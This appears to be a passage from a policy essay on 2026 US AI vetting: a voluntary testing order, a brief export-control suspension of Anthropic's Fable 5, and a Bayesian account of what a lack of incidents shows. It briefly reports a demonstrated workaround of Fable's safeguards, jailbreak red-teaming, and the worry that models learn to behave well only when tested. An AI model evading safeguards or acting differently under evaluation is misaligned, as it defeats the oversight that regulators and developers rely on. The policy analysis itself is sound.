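Another difficulty with the strictest-rule approach is that people can imagine a disaster under almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few AI models are allowed, a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A regulator who tried to rule out every imaginable catastrophe would have to forbid both releasing a model widely and restricting it to a few companies. Regulators can use imagined scenarios to decide what to test for, but they still need to judge how likely each one is.

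### The American vetting dispute of 2026

Until 2026, most of this argument was about rules that the United States did not have. In April of that year, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimise regulation. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order about testing such models. An earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days to review each one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an unsigned draft that would have made the review compulsory.

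The order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order says that the section setting out this arrangement does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance". Much of the rest of the order is resilience policy of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan want, including a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and better defensive tools for rural hospitals and local utilities.

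Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

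Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It had received verbal evidence but no written technical case.

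In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior administration official says that Anthropic was unwilling to address the concerns and that its response created a lack of trust.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable was back the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request.

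In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the result a "licensing system in disguise". It considers the FDA's approval process deeply flawed, but prefers it in some respects to what happened to Fable. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that Congress can oversee. With Fable, nobody outside the negotiations knew what had made the model too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough. The institute wants Congress to create a system that covers only significant risks, with published reasons for each decision and a right for companies to appeal.

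The record supports the complaint about secrecy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June order disclaims any power to require approval. But two of the institute's claims don't fit the events very well.

It treats the suspension as part of the evaluation process that the executive order established. But the order gave agencies 60 days to design that process, and they had not finished when the suspension ended. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* dates the confirmation that the framework was final to 3 August. Officials imposed the suspension under a separate power over exports, which they could have used without the order.

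The institute also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. If so, a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight, which may be a worse problem than retaliation for refusing, at least for anyone trying to plan. Retaliation is still a possible motive, since Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, but it can't be confirmed from the public evidence.

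The suspension has all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks. Officials acted before any publicly reported harm, the burden fell on a company and its customers, and there was no public process. The June order shows these marks much less. The Cato Institute's own analyst, Juan Londoño, had called it "a step in the right direction", according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. However, he feared that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government.

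### What silence proves

Anthropic reported that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company still expected someone to find one eventually. In the wider dispute, people disagree about what to conclude when no failure has been seen. Some say that years of AI use without a catastrophe show that the fear is exaggerated, while others reply that the absence of a catastrophe means nothing because the danger would stay hidden until it struck.

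Bayes' rule shows how much each of them is entitled to conclude. Let h be the probability that a hazard exists, before anyone looks. Let s be the detection power, the chance that the search would have produced a warning by now if the hazard were real. If there has been no warning, the probability falls to

h(1 − s) / (1 − hs)

If the starting probability that a danger exists is 10% and the detection power is 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability to 8.2%. With a detection power of 90%, it falls to 1.1%.

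| Probability before looking | After silence, if detection power is 20% | After silence, if detection power is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |

People who are reassured by a lack of reported incidents assume that s, the probability of detecting a hazard if it exists, is high, while people who find it meaningless assume that s is near zero. Both groups need to give an estimate of s. The first group can't assume that AI monitoring detects hazards as well as drug surveillance does, because AI incident reporting is much weaker. The second group can't simply assert that s is zero, because if no search could ever find the hazard, no evidence could lower its probability and the claim that it exists would be untestable.

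Detection power also depends on how long people have been looking. Suppose a hazard would produce a visible sign once every ten years on average, and people would recognise half of these signs. The chance of at least one recognised sign in two years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Two years without one would lower the probability that the hazard exists from 10% to only 9.1%.

Better surveillance would narrow the disagreement between people with very different starting points, but not end it. In the table, the person who starts at 50% still thinks the hazard far more likely after a good search than the person who starts at 1% does, but the gap between them shrinks from 49 percentage points to about nine. That may be small enough for them to support the same policy.

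The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that people agree on what counts as a warning. The AI incidents of 2026 show how hard it can be to agree. Someone worried about loss of control can treat the attack on Hugging Face as the warning sign they expected, while a critic can treat it as a badly designed test that went wrong and note that the company shut the models down.

### Comparing the two mistakes

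A government can restrict a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. In the simplest comparison, a restriction is worth its cost if

h × e × L > C

where h is the probability that the hazard would cause a disaster, e is the share of that risk the restriction removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the restriction. Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It is then worth imposing if h is above 2%. After a search without warnings, an official who started at 10% should impose the restriction if the search had 20% detection power, since h is still 8.2%, and should not if it had 90%.

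A test's sensitivity also affects how long a temporary ban should last. If testers have a 90% chance of finding the hazard, one clean test is enough to bring the probability below the 2% threshold. If they have a 20% chance, it would take eight clean tests in a row, and eight would be enough only if each test's chance of missing the hazard were independent of the others. Without a sensitive test, a government that suspends a model has no good way to decide when to bring it back.

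Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the other terms at least as much as h. If comparable open-weight models appear within months, a restriction might remove only a tenth of the risk, which would raise the threshold to 10%. Even the weaker search would then leave the hazard below the threshold. If nonproliferation makes disasters more likely overall, e is negative and no probability can justify the restriction. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any cost, which is absurd as a guide to policy.

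Doubts about the numbers are reasonable, but a regulator who declines to estimate them still has to decide whether to allow a release. A regulator who allows it is implicitly judging that the expected harm is smaller than what would be lost by stopping it. Working through a range of values at least shows which disagreement matters most.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can recover from them. Anthropic's customers got Fable back after 19 days. They lost some work, and people who used the model to defend computer systems lost some protection. But the government could correct its decision, whereas nobody could undo the release of a pathogen. This favours short restrictions when the possible harm is irreversible. The case for open-ended restrictions is much weaker because the losses accumulate and can also be irreversible, as when people die waiting for a cure that the restrictions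 delayed.

### People who want both

Many participants fall between the two camps. Some accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but want evidence that a test is reliable before a government uses it to block a product. Carpenter and Ezell are close to this view. They warn that current red-teaming can give misleading results, and that training may teach models to behave well only when tested. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not meet that standard, and claimed that applying the same rule to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

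A regulator can reasonably ask for reliability, but not for a success rate against catastrophes that have never happened. It could ask for evidence about the steps that testers can check, such as whether a test detects a dangerous ability in a model known to have it. The government could also have compared Fable with the models already on sale, as Anthropic did in its defence.

Others want compulsory tests before release as well as surveillance afterwards. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with compulsory government testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder adds that compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval rules in medicine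 already coexist with liability and other forms of oversight, so supporting one does not require rejecting the others.

The main opponents in this dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and the AI Futures Project on the other, all support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The AI Futures Project describes the pair as "maybe 75% allies". They disagree mostly about restricting access before a harm has occurred. The measures they agree on would also help with that disagreement, because they would make it easier to estimate detection power, which each side now has to guess. The June order does less to help with these estimates, because its benchmark is classified and the White House official who confirmed in August that the testing framework was complete gave no details of its contents.
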